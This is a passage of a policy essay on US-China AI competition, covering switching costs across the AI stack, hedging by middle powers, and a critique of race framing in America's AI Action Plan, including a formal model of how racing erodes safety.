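Forecasts of lasting dependence are right only if it is hard to switch suppliers, and how hard it is varies greatly between layers of the AI stack. The table gives rough estimates of how long switching would take a large organisation.

| Layer | What leaving involves | Time | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model used over the internet | Connecting to another model, then rewriting and testing instructions | Days or weeks | Weak |
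| Open-weight model adapted to the user's data | Repeating the adaptation on a new model | Weeks or months | Weak |
| Applications and agents | Moving records, retraining staff and reconnecting other software | Months or more | Plausible |
| Chips and their software | Buying new hardware and rewriting code | Months or years | Strong |
| Data centres | Building elsewhere, with new power and cooling | Years | Strongest |

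AI Singapore built its earlier models on American ones from Meta and Google, so its switch to Qwen shows how easily a developer can change base models, and it could switch back just as easily. In terms of Arthur's adoption model, each earlier user adds little to a language model's value for the next user, because models from different companies all accept and produce ordinary text.

The House chairs nonetheless warn that removing Chinese models later would take years. Both views can be right, because one team can quickly replace the model in one product, but a government that wanted to remove every copy would first have to find them all, including those that software suppliers had adapted and renamed. Users also depend on China for new versions. Nobody can take back a downloaded model, but its maker can stop releasing new ones, and an old model loses much of its value within a year or two.

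Applications are more likely to cause lock-in than the models inside them. A tax office that has built its procedures around one company's assistant, stored years of records in it and connected it to other systems may find switching expensive even if a better model is available. Kratsios's comparison with Huawei is most convincing for applications and hardware.

Chips tie buyers to a supplier through software, because engineers write and tune their code for that supplier's tools, most often Nvidia's. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei's Ascend chips shows how hard switching can be. Data-centre chips need replacing every several years, so owners can change supplier then, though the building's power and cooling may better suit the old supplier's chips.

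A data centre is hard to move, so building one commits the seller as well as the buyer. Once American companies have spent billions of dollars in Abu Dhabi, the UAE can bargain over electricity, taxes and permits, and the owners are exposed to the region's dangers. Iran has already threatened OpenAI's $30 billion site there, according to The Next Web. Smith's argument for getting there first is therefore strongest for data centres, where only American companies can currently supply large projects, and weakest for models, where China is most competitive.

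### Followers, hedgers and customers

*Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership* (Fang and Zhang, 2025) argues that a country leads others when it sets rules and standards that they accept, not merely when it is ahead or sells a lot. Buying a country's technology or imitating it does not count as following. In the mid-twentieth century, Toyota studied Ford's methods and Japanese companies imported American machinery in order to overtake the American carmakers, which they later did. Fang and Zhang work at universities in Beijing, but their definition does not favour China. By their standard, the countries that copied the American ban on Huawei were following the United States, while buying Huawei's equipment did not make a country a follower of China.

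| State or group | Behaviour | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Founding signatory of Pax Silica, with a long-standing fear of China | Balancing against China |
| UAE | Gave up Huawei equipment and accepted American monitoring in return for chips | Bandwagoning for gain, with some hedging |
| Singapore | Founding signatory, while its national AI programme builds on Qwen | Hedging between layers |
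| European Union | Sought renewed access to American models while calling for its own | Hedging against American unreliability |
| Chatbot users in Belarus, Cuba and Russia | Use DeepSeek where ChatGPT is unavailable | Little choice |
| Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker | Use cheap Chinese models | Ordinary purchases |

The UAE comes closest to following, since it has accepted American rules about who may use its data centres. Even this case is uncertain, because Fang and Zhang say leadership involves shared purposes as well as compliance, and G42 might drop the rules if it could get equally good chips without them. G42 is also spreading its risks. In July 2026 it joined an alliance started by Nvidia to promote open AI models, and its chief executive called such models "essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). It has also agreed to install a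 supercomputer in India, and *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants* (Ghosh, 2026) presents this as a challenge to the largest American companies. But the machine will use chips from Cerebras, which is also American, so G42 is reducing its dependence on particular American companies more than its dependence on the United States.

Most of these governments accept American terms for the parts of the AI stack that only American companies can supply, and avoid committing to one power for the rest. This could change quickly if Huawei began exporting chips in large numbers, or if Washington required users of American chips to avoid Chinese models.

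### Will neutrality remain possible?

Anton Leicht warned in July 2025 that the two powers might leave middle-sized countries little room to hedge. In the scenario he considers hardest for them, the United States restricts its best systems for security reasons while China, unable to close the gap, spreads cheaper ones freely. Each government must then accept the political sacrifices of aligning with Washington or settle for easier alignment with China. Choosing China could go badly wrong if the restricted American systems turned out to be vital for security. Leicht argues that a country seeking access to those systems would have to make itself indispensable to American supply chains and prove that it could prevent leaks.

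Events in the summer of 2026 partly fit this description. Washington restricted Mythos because of its hacking abilities, and Europeans lost a tool that could have helped them defend their networks. G42 is trying to earn its place in much the way Leicht described. But the controls on Fable and Mythos lasted only 18 days, and many governments still use both American and Chinese technology.

How much room remains depends largely on how far open models lag behind the best closed ones. Rhodium Group expects China to match Mythos within months. If it does and releases the model openly, a country shut out by Washington would face a delay rather than a permanent loss. If the gap widens, or Beijing decides that such models are too dangerous to give away, the free alternative disappears and Leicht's warning becomes much more serious. The Next Web reports that China has been considering export controls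 on its own models and chips, so a decision by Beijing to withhold them is a real possibility.

Rhodium Group proposes that allies combine their purchasing power. China's protected home market and enormous factories let its companies sell in huge volumes, cut costs and spend more on research, and no Western country can match that alone. Rhodium Group wants the rich democracies and partners such as South Korea, Taiwan and Mexico to agree on common security standards for telecoms networks and connected devices, which would exclude many Chinese products. Companies from the participating countries would then have a market large enough to justify new factories. Losing these markets would also hurt China, which needs foreign customers to profit from its manufacturing strength.

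The proposal is a form of balancing, and it gives more weight to allies' interests than a plan to sell them American products. The United States relies on Japanese, Taiwanese and Dutch companies to make its chips, so they have something to bargain with. The proposal's main weakness is that members would have to pay more for some goods and risk retaliation from China, which controls many of the raw materials, magnets and batteries their factories need. Europe's quarrels over removing Huawei equipment show how hard it is to share such burdens. The plan would also do more to keep out Chinese routers and robots than Chinese models, because companies can download the models.

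## Race framing in American AI policy: how cascade predictions become decisions

Race framing means describing AI development as a contest with a finish line and one winner. The Trump administration organised its AI policy around this idea in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025 with "Winning the Race" on its cover. In the introduction, Kratsios, Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards and gain wide economic and military advantages, and that the United States must win this race as it won the space race.

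### What the Action Plan takes for granted

The claim about standards is a cascade prediction. It assumes that other countries will adopt the leader's technology because the leader is the largest, but the three signatories gave no reason why size would have that effect. A later chapter predicts the corresponding loss if the United States fails to meet foreign demand for AI, which it calls "an unforced error, causing these countries to turn to our rivals". It proposes turning today's American lead into "an enduring global alliance".

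The comparison with the space race is weaker than it sounds, since few governments changed sides the way Lyndon Johnson forecast in 1961. Kennedy also chose a finish line that everyone could recognise, a Moon landing. The Action Plan doesn't define what would count as an American win, so officials can use the race to justify a measure for as long as China has an AI industry.

One passage even assumes, realistically, that the United States will have a short lead rather than a lasting victory. In the chapter on testing models for national security risks, the White House calls the risks of American models a likely "preview" of what adversaries will have "in the near future".

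The table lists the plan's main measures and asks whether each would still make sense if nobody could win outright.

| Measure | Why the race seems to require it | Case for it without a single winner |
|---|---|---|
| Repeal federal rules that hinder AI, and limit AI funding for states with burdensome ones | Delay could cost the United States its lead | Depends on the rule |
| Speed up permits for data centres and chip factories | The largest ecosystem needs the most computing power | Good, if customers want the computing power |
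| Help companies export complete AI packages | Foreign buyers will otherwise turn to rivals | Moderate, as ordinary export promotion |
| Check where chips are, and control more parts of chipmaking machines | Adversaries must not benefit from American innovation | Good, if the chips have military uses |
| Put tariffs on allies that supply what Washington withholds | One supplier can undo the controls | Weak, if allies resist as they did in 1982 |
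| Test models for cyber and biological dangers | The leader meets new dangers first | Strong, because the dangers exist whoever leads |

Most of these measures have some other justification, so someone can reject race framing and still support them. The framing matters more when two aims conflict, for example when a safety rule would delay an American product. If second place means permanent defeat, almost any delay is unacceptable.

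*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) connects the race framing to Trump's early decision to rescind President Biden's order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information. Trump then told officials to change policies that might hold AI back, and six months later he published his AI Action Plan. The order of events fits the paper's argument, but the race was not the only motive. The 2024 Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order partly because the party thought it imposed left-wing ideas on AI.

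### What officials have said since

Officials have used the AI race to defend different decisions. In May 2025 Sacks cited the need "to win the AI race" as a reason to export advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. Supporters of export controls cite the same race to justify withholding chips from China. When the Action Plan came out, Rubio called winning "non-negotiable" in a White House statement (2025).

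In September 2026 Amodei said the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly agreed. When a reporter asked Trump the next day about slowing down or regulating AI, he said he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He accepted that some regulation was needed but gave no specifics, blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", and argued that winning would help with the risks. Before a summit with President Xi Jinping later that month, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

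Trump softened his tone after his party's losses in the November midterm elections. He told CBS, "I don't mind guardrails," and was open to working on them with Democrats. But he would not accept rules that left the United States trailing China in "a deep second position", and he claimed that the Chinese had no such restrictions (Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026)). That claim is wrong. China has one of the most heavily regulated AI industries in the world, and its government reviews models before public release, as Graylin points out in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Many of the Chinese rules concern political content rather than dangerous abilities, but they still slow companies down.

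On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. News organisations disagree about his next sentence. He opposes "any form of robust regulation" in Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), but "any form of globalist regulation" in Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). The first version rules out strict domestic rules, while the second rules out only international ones and is more consistent with what he had told CBS. At the same talks, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

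As of the start of December 2026, the president accepts guardrails in principle, but only as strict as China's progress allows. His government has also tightened the rules on renting American chips to Chinese companies. These positions are consistent under race framing, which treats slowing China as a gain and slowing American companies as a loss.

### Why such beliefs last

Most cascade forecasts in the historical cases did badly, but leaders keep making them. *Dominoes and Bandwagons* (Jervis and Snyder, 1991), a collection of essays on the superpowers' strategic beliefs, examines whether domino beliefs are a rational response to danger, a psychological reaction, or a tactic in domestic politics.

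#### A rational response

A leader can act on a forecast without thinking it likely. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, argues that a state may rationally fight a war it will probably lose if victory would bring large gains and defeat would be little worse than giving in. He also warns against judging a forecast by a single outcome, since a 90% estimate may have been sound even if the event did not happen.

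If this explanation is right, we would expect officials to give odds, revise them as evidence comes in, and weigh the harms of acting. American leaders did badly by this standard over Vietnam, since the CIA's papers of 1964 and 1967 gave them reasons to expect milder consequences and had little visible effect on the war. The public statements on AI contain no odds. In September 2026, Huawei shelved its plans to export AI chips, which should have led everyone to push back their estimates of when it could take foreign markets. An internal paper that revised the American estimate after this news would be good evidence that officials hold their beliefs rationally.

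#### A psychological reaction

Jervis observes that people feel losses more strongly than gains, and that statesmen apply the domino theory unevenly. They expect other states to resist when their own country gains, but assume that any loss will lead to more losses. The Action Plan is somewhat uneven in the same way. In the plan, countries turn to America's rivals simply because Washington fails to supply them, but winning them over takes loans, diplomacy and the work of several agencies.

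The difference might also be real, since Chinese models are cheap and buyers may need no persuading. A fairer test would be to ask officials to forecast the effects of two equal events, such as a country switching from American to Chinese AI and a similar country switching the other way. If they expected neighbours to copy only the first switch, their belief would be based more on fear than on evidence. If the psychological explanation is right, officials should also express the same fears in private, even when those fears are politically inconvenient.

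#### A tactic in domestic politics

According to Jervis, voters and opposition parties punish a government more for losing something than for failing to gain something. A politician who wants money for a programme therefore has a reason to present it as preventing a loss. The clearest evidence for this explanation would be private papers in which politicians doubted forecasts they stated with certainty in public speeches. Another sign would be a forecast that changed with the audience or the bill under discussion.

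Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* applies this explanation to AI companies, arguing that they began emphasising China to avoid unwanted regulation, gain an advantage at home or profit from geopolitical conflict. Having these motives doesn't mean the companies disbelieved their own warnings. The September 2026 appeals to slow down also complicate the argument. A slowdown might suit companies that are already ahead, but companies that promoted the race only to escape restraint would not ask for one.

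Events in November 2026 give the political explanation more support. Business Standard reported that Jensen Huang had played an outsized role in shaping White House policy on AI and China. After he left Nvidia amid an alleged espionage scandal, members of Congress who favoured a harder line renewed their push for stricter controls, and the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access. Huawei's factories and foreign demand for its chips had not changed much that month. The allegations included possible chip smuggling, which was a reason to tighten the rules, but the timing suggests that the choice between the two opposing chip forecasts depended partly on who had influence in Washington.

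Each of these explanations can be true of some people, and those who hear a slogan for years can come to believe it even if it began as a tactic.

#### Who gains from each forecast

| Forecast | Policy it supports | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| Selling chips will let China catch up | Strict export controls | American model developers, who face weaker Chinese rivals |
| Refusing to sell will make Huawei a world supplier | More chip sales to China | Nvidia |
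| Countries will keep the first AI stack they install | Export finance and faster permits | Chip designers, cloud companies and data-centre builders |
| Safety rules will let China win | Lighter regulation | AI developers and their investors |
| Foreign AI will make a country dependent | Subsidies for domestic AI | Local developers, such as Mistral in France |
| There is no race to win | Narrower controls and more trade | Chinese AI companies and Western companies with business in China |

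The responses collected in the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) follow this pattern. The chip designer Arm welcomed the promotion of exports, the head of software company Box liked the removal of "roadblocks", and the Business Roundtable, which represents large companies, supported faster permits. Having an interest in a forecast does not make it false, and people on both sides have one. Graylin, for example, who rejects the race, spent 35 years helping American multinationals build technology businesses in China. Still, a forecast deserves more weight when it comes from someone who would lose money if governments acted on it.

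### When a 5% risk justifies action

The best argument for acting on an unlikely cascade is that its cost could be enormous. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Chinese AI will displace American AI across most of the world, and that this would cost the United States $1 trillion. The expected loss is then $50 billion. A programme that costs $10 billion and cuts the chance to 1% reduces the expected loss by $40 billion, so it is worth $30 billion more than it costs. An official could reasonably support it while believing the cascade would probably never happen.

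The programme's value depends on how much it reduces the risk, not just on how large the risk is. If the same $10 billion cut the chance from 5% to 4.5%, it would save only an expected $5 billion. A rival's response can also make the reduction smaller. If China matched the American effort and the chance fell only to 4%, the programme would save an expected $10 billion and break even.

The answer can also change once the programme has risks of its own. In general, it is worthwhile if

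(*p* − *p*′) × *L* > *C* + *q* × *M*

Here *p* is the chance of the feared loss without the programme, *p*′ is the chance with it, *L* is the size of the loss and *C* is the programme's cost. The programme also raises the chance of another disaster by *q*, and *M* is the size of the loss from that disaster.

| What the calculation includes | Net value of the programme |
|---|---|
| Its cost and the fall in risk from 5% to 1% | +$30 billion |
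| Also a 0.4-point rise in the chance of a war costing $5 trillion | +$10 billion |
| Also a 0.4-point rise in the chance of an AI disaster costing $5 trillion | −$10 billion |

The programme stops being worthwhile once it raises the combined chance of these $5 trillion disasters by more than 0.6 percentage points. Nobody can measure a change that small in the risk of war. But anyone who argues that a small chance of a huge loss justifies action also has to count any small chance of a huge loss that the action creates.

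All these figures are invented. Jervis makes the general point in *Rational Deterrence* that theories of rational choice do not supply an actor's values and beliefs, which only empirical research can provide. The formula can show which numbers a policy depends on, but not whether the chance of a cascade is 5%.

#### Provoking the rival

Cascade predictions can plausibly lead to war. Jervis argues that Germany and Austria attacked in 1914 largely because they believed events were moving against them, and that Japan reasoned similarly in 1941. Japan overestimated its chance of victory, but it could have preferred war even without expecting to win, because it equated giving up its domination of China with national ruin.

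A Chinese government that believed an American victory in AI would be permanent could make the same calculation. It might blockade Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, before the United States could use its lead. Repeating the American claim that the winner takes a lasting advantage therefore carries some risk, whether or not the claim is true, because China's leaders might believe it and act on it.

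#### Cutting safety work

An essay in Foreign Affairs (2019) warned that the perception of a race would prompt every country "to rush to deploy unsafe AI systems". The AI risk researchers Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had built a simple model of such a race in 2013. Each team decides how much speed to give up for safety. The fastest team builds the AI and avoids disaster with probability *s*, its safety level. Each team's enmity towards the others, *e*, ranges from 0, if it would be just as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, to 1, if it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

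Suppose there are two teams that know each other's strength, and the leader is ahead by *d*. The follower can overtake only by being less safe than the leader by at least *d*, which leaves it a survival chance of about *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, the outcome is worth *s* × (1 − *e*) to it. The follower will hold back as long as the second figure is at least as large as the first, so the safest level the leader can afford is

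*s* = *d* / *e*, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can maintain a safety level of 60%. If enmity rises to 1, safety falls to 30% and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 70%, although neither team's strength has changed.

The model supports part of each side's case. A larger lead lets the leader be more cautious, which is the best defence of Trump's claim that winning would help with the risks. But talk of total defeat increases enmity, which cancels that benefit. A lead also helps only if the leader gives up some of it to work on safety, and in September 2026 Trump answered a proposal to slow down by saying he wanted to keep the lead.

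The space race provides some evidence on how racing affects safety and whether a pause loses the race. In January 1967 a fire killed three American astronauts during a ground test in a capsule full of flammable material and pure oxygen. That April a Soviet cosmonaut died when the parachute of his new Soyuz spacecraft failed. Soviet managers had launched him although every uncrewed test of the craft had gone badly wrong. Engineers on both sides had been working under intense pressure to be first. Each country then stopped flying crews for about a year and a half to fix its spacecraft. The United States still won the race to the Moon and met Kennedy's deadline, though NASA was lucky that its rival had to stop too.

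The Action Plan still recommends safety work, including research on understanding and controlling AI systems, tests of the most advanced models, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Race framing threatens this work mainly when the work would delay a model's release.

### The case against a single race

In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, denies that the contest has one winner. He describes separate competitions in advanced models, computing power, worldwide adoption, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in another. He expects the United States to stay ahead in the most advanced services while China spreads cheaper technology and puts AI into more machines. He calls this outcome "asymmetric" bipolarity.

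Kahl's argument doesn't imply that the United States should compete less. He criticised Trump's decision to sell China H200 chips because it could help Chinese companies gain ground, and he sees computing power as America's main advantage. By his figures, American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10%. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races with China, including one to bring AI into national security organisations and another to bring it into the economy while managing the disruption. On this view, race framing is harmful because it concentrates money and attention on whichever race is the one where progress is easiest to see.

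Graylin goes further and questions the "decisive strategic advantage", the idea that the first country to build AI as capable as people would gain an irreversible lead. He argues that AI improves continuously, so no threshold separates the winner from the rest, and that rivals copy each advance. He estimates that Chinese models are two or three months behind American ones, down from a lag of 12 to 14 months. Other estimates are longer, so the gap has probably narrowed more slowly than he suggests.

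Graylin's alternative relies on the stag hunt from game theory, in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each can catch a hare alone. He casts superintelligence as the stag, which the United States is chasing alone while China collects hares by using ordinary AI in factories and hospitals. The analogy assumes that no country can build superintelligence by itself, which is what Graylin needs to prove. American companies clearly think they can build it. His point about hares is sounder, since a country can gain a great deal from ordinary AI.

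Graylin also proposes replacing the arms race with a "Space Race innovation model" that would benefit everyone, so he and the White House both cite the Space Race but recommend opposite policies. One of the benefits he credits to it, Teflon, was discovered in 1938, before the Space Race began. He concedes that some export controls could allow more time for military preparations if a war came.

In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) thinks that most countries are wrong to race, because open models give them sufficient AI within months, and that they should concentrate on managing their dependence on suppliers. For the United States and China, however, he considers AI "genuinely first-past-the-post". These two claims are hard to combine, because if open models let other countries quickly catch up with the leader, they also help the loser of the Chinese-American race catch up. Späth can hold both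 claims only if the leader uses its advantage within those few months or finds a way to stop the copying, and he accepts that whether it can stop the copying is still undecided.

Some defenders of race framing do not want stricter controls. R Street's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* argues that American restrictions alienated allies, and that many countries are turning towards Beijing as Chinese open models spread. It names none of those countries, but its advice to release good American open models would make sense even if no country were turning towards Beijing.

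### A lead that needs no followers

The strongest reply to these critics, and to much of the historical record, is that a technological lead can give a country military power even if no ally or market follows it. European states turned industrial strength into military strength and by 1914 occupied or controlled more than 80% of the world's land, according to a 2023 essay in Foreign Affairs. In the Second World War, Allied factories at their peak made over 3.5 times as many aircraft and tanks as the Axis powers.

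AI already affects how fast armies can fight. According to Späth, the AI system Maven helped American planners select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours in February 2026. In an earlier test, 20 people using it matched the speed and efficiency of a 2,000-person targeting team from the 2003 Iraq War. These figures measure output, not whether the targets were well chosen or the strikes achieved their political purpose. But an army that can plan a hundred times faster per person has an advantage over one that cannot, and that advantage does not depend on which chips countries such as Kenya or Brazil buy.

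The same war also shows why the newest model may matter less than race framing implies. Graylin cites reports that planners used a 20-month-old version of Claude, because the Pentagon can take more than a year to approve a model for classified work. If that is right, the United States fought with AI well behind the best available, and China could have had something comparable. The military advantage came from connecting the model to data and training people to use it.

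Being first also mattered less than scale in the wars that the reply relies on. Germany was the first to use ballistic missiles and jet fighters on a large scale in combat, but it lost to countries that far outproduced it. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons, from 1945 to 1949, helped force Japan's surrender but did not stop the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin. Dan Wang, a writer on China and technology, doubts that superintelligence would be decisive, and the Lowy Institute takes up his comparison with nuclear weapons.

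The argument that a short lead matters is stronger for cyber power. A country whose AI finds software flaws a few months before anyone else's can repair its own systems and break into a rival's. Graylin notes that a publicly available OpenAI model soon matched Anthropic's Mythos on new hacking benchmarks, and concludes that such advantages are temporary. But an intruder who gets into a power company's network may remain there long after the victim's tools have caught up.

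The reply is much stronger if AI speeds up AI research, because a small lead could then grow instead of shrinking. This possibility is the main reason to take the idea of a decisive lead seriously even though most cascade forecasts have failed. Chinese models have stayed within months of the best released American ones since 2023, which is evidence against a growing lead so far. But that record is weak evidence about unreleased models, or about a period in which AI systems do most of the research and the country with more chips can run more of them.

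A military version of the race supports only part of the Action Plan, namely controls on chips and chipmaking machines, secure data centres, cyber defence and faster military testing. It gives little reason to subsidise exports to countries with no military importance, and it makes careful evaluation more urgent, because an army gains nothing by being the first to rely on faulty AI.
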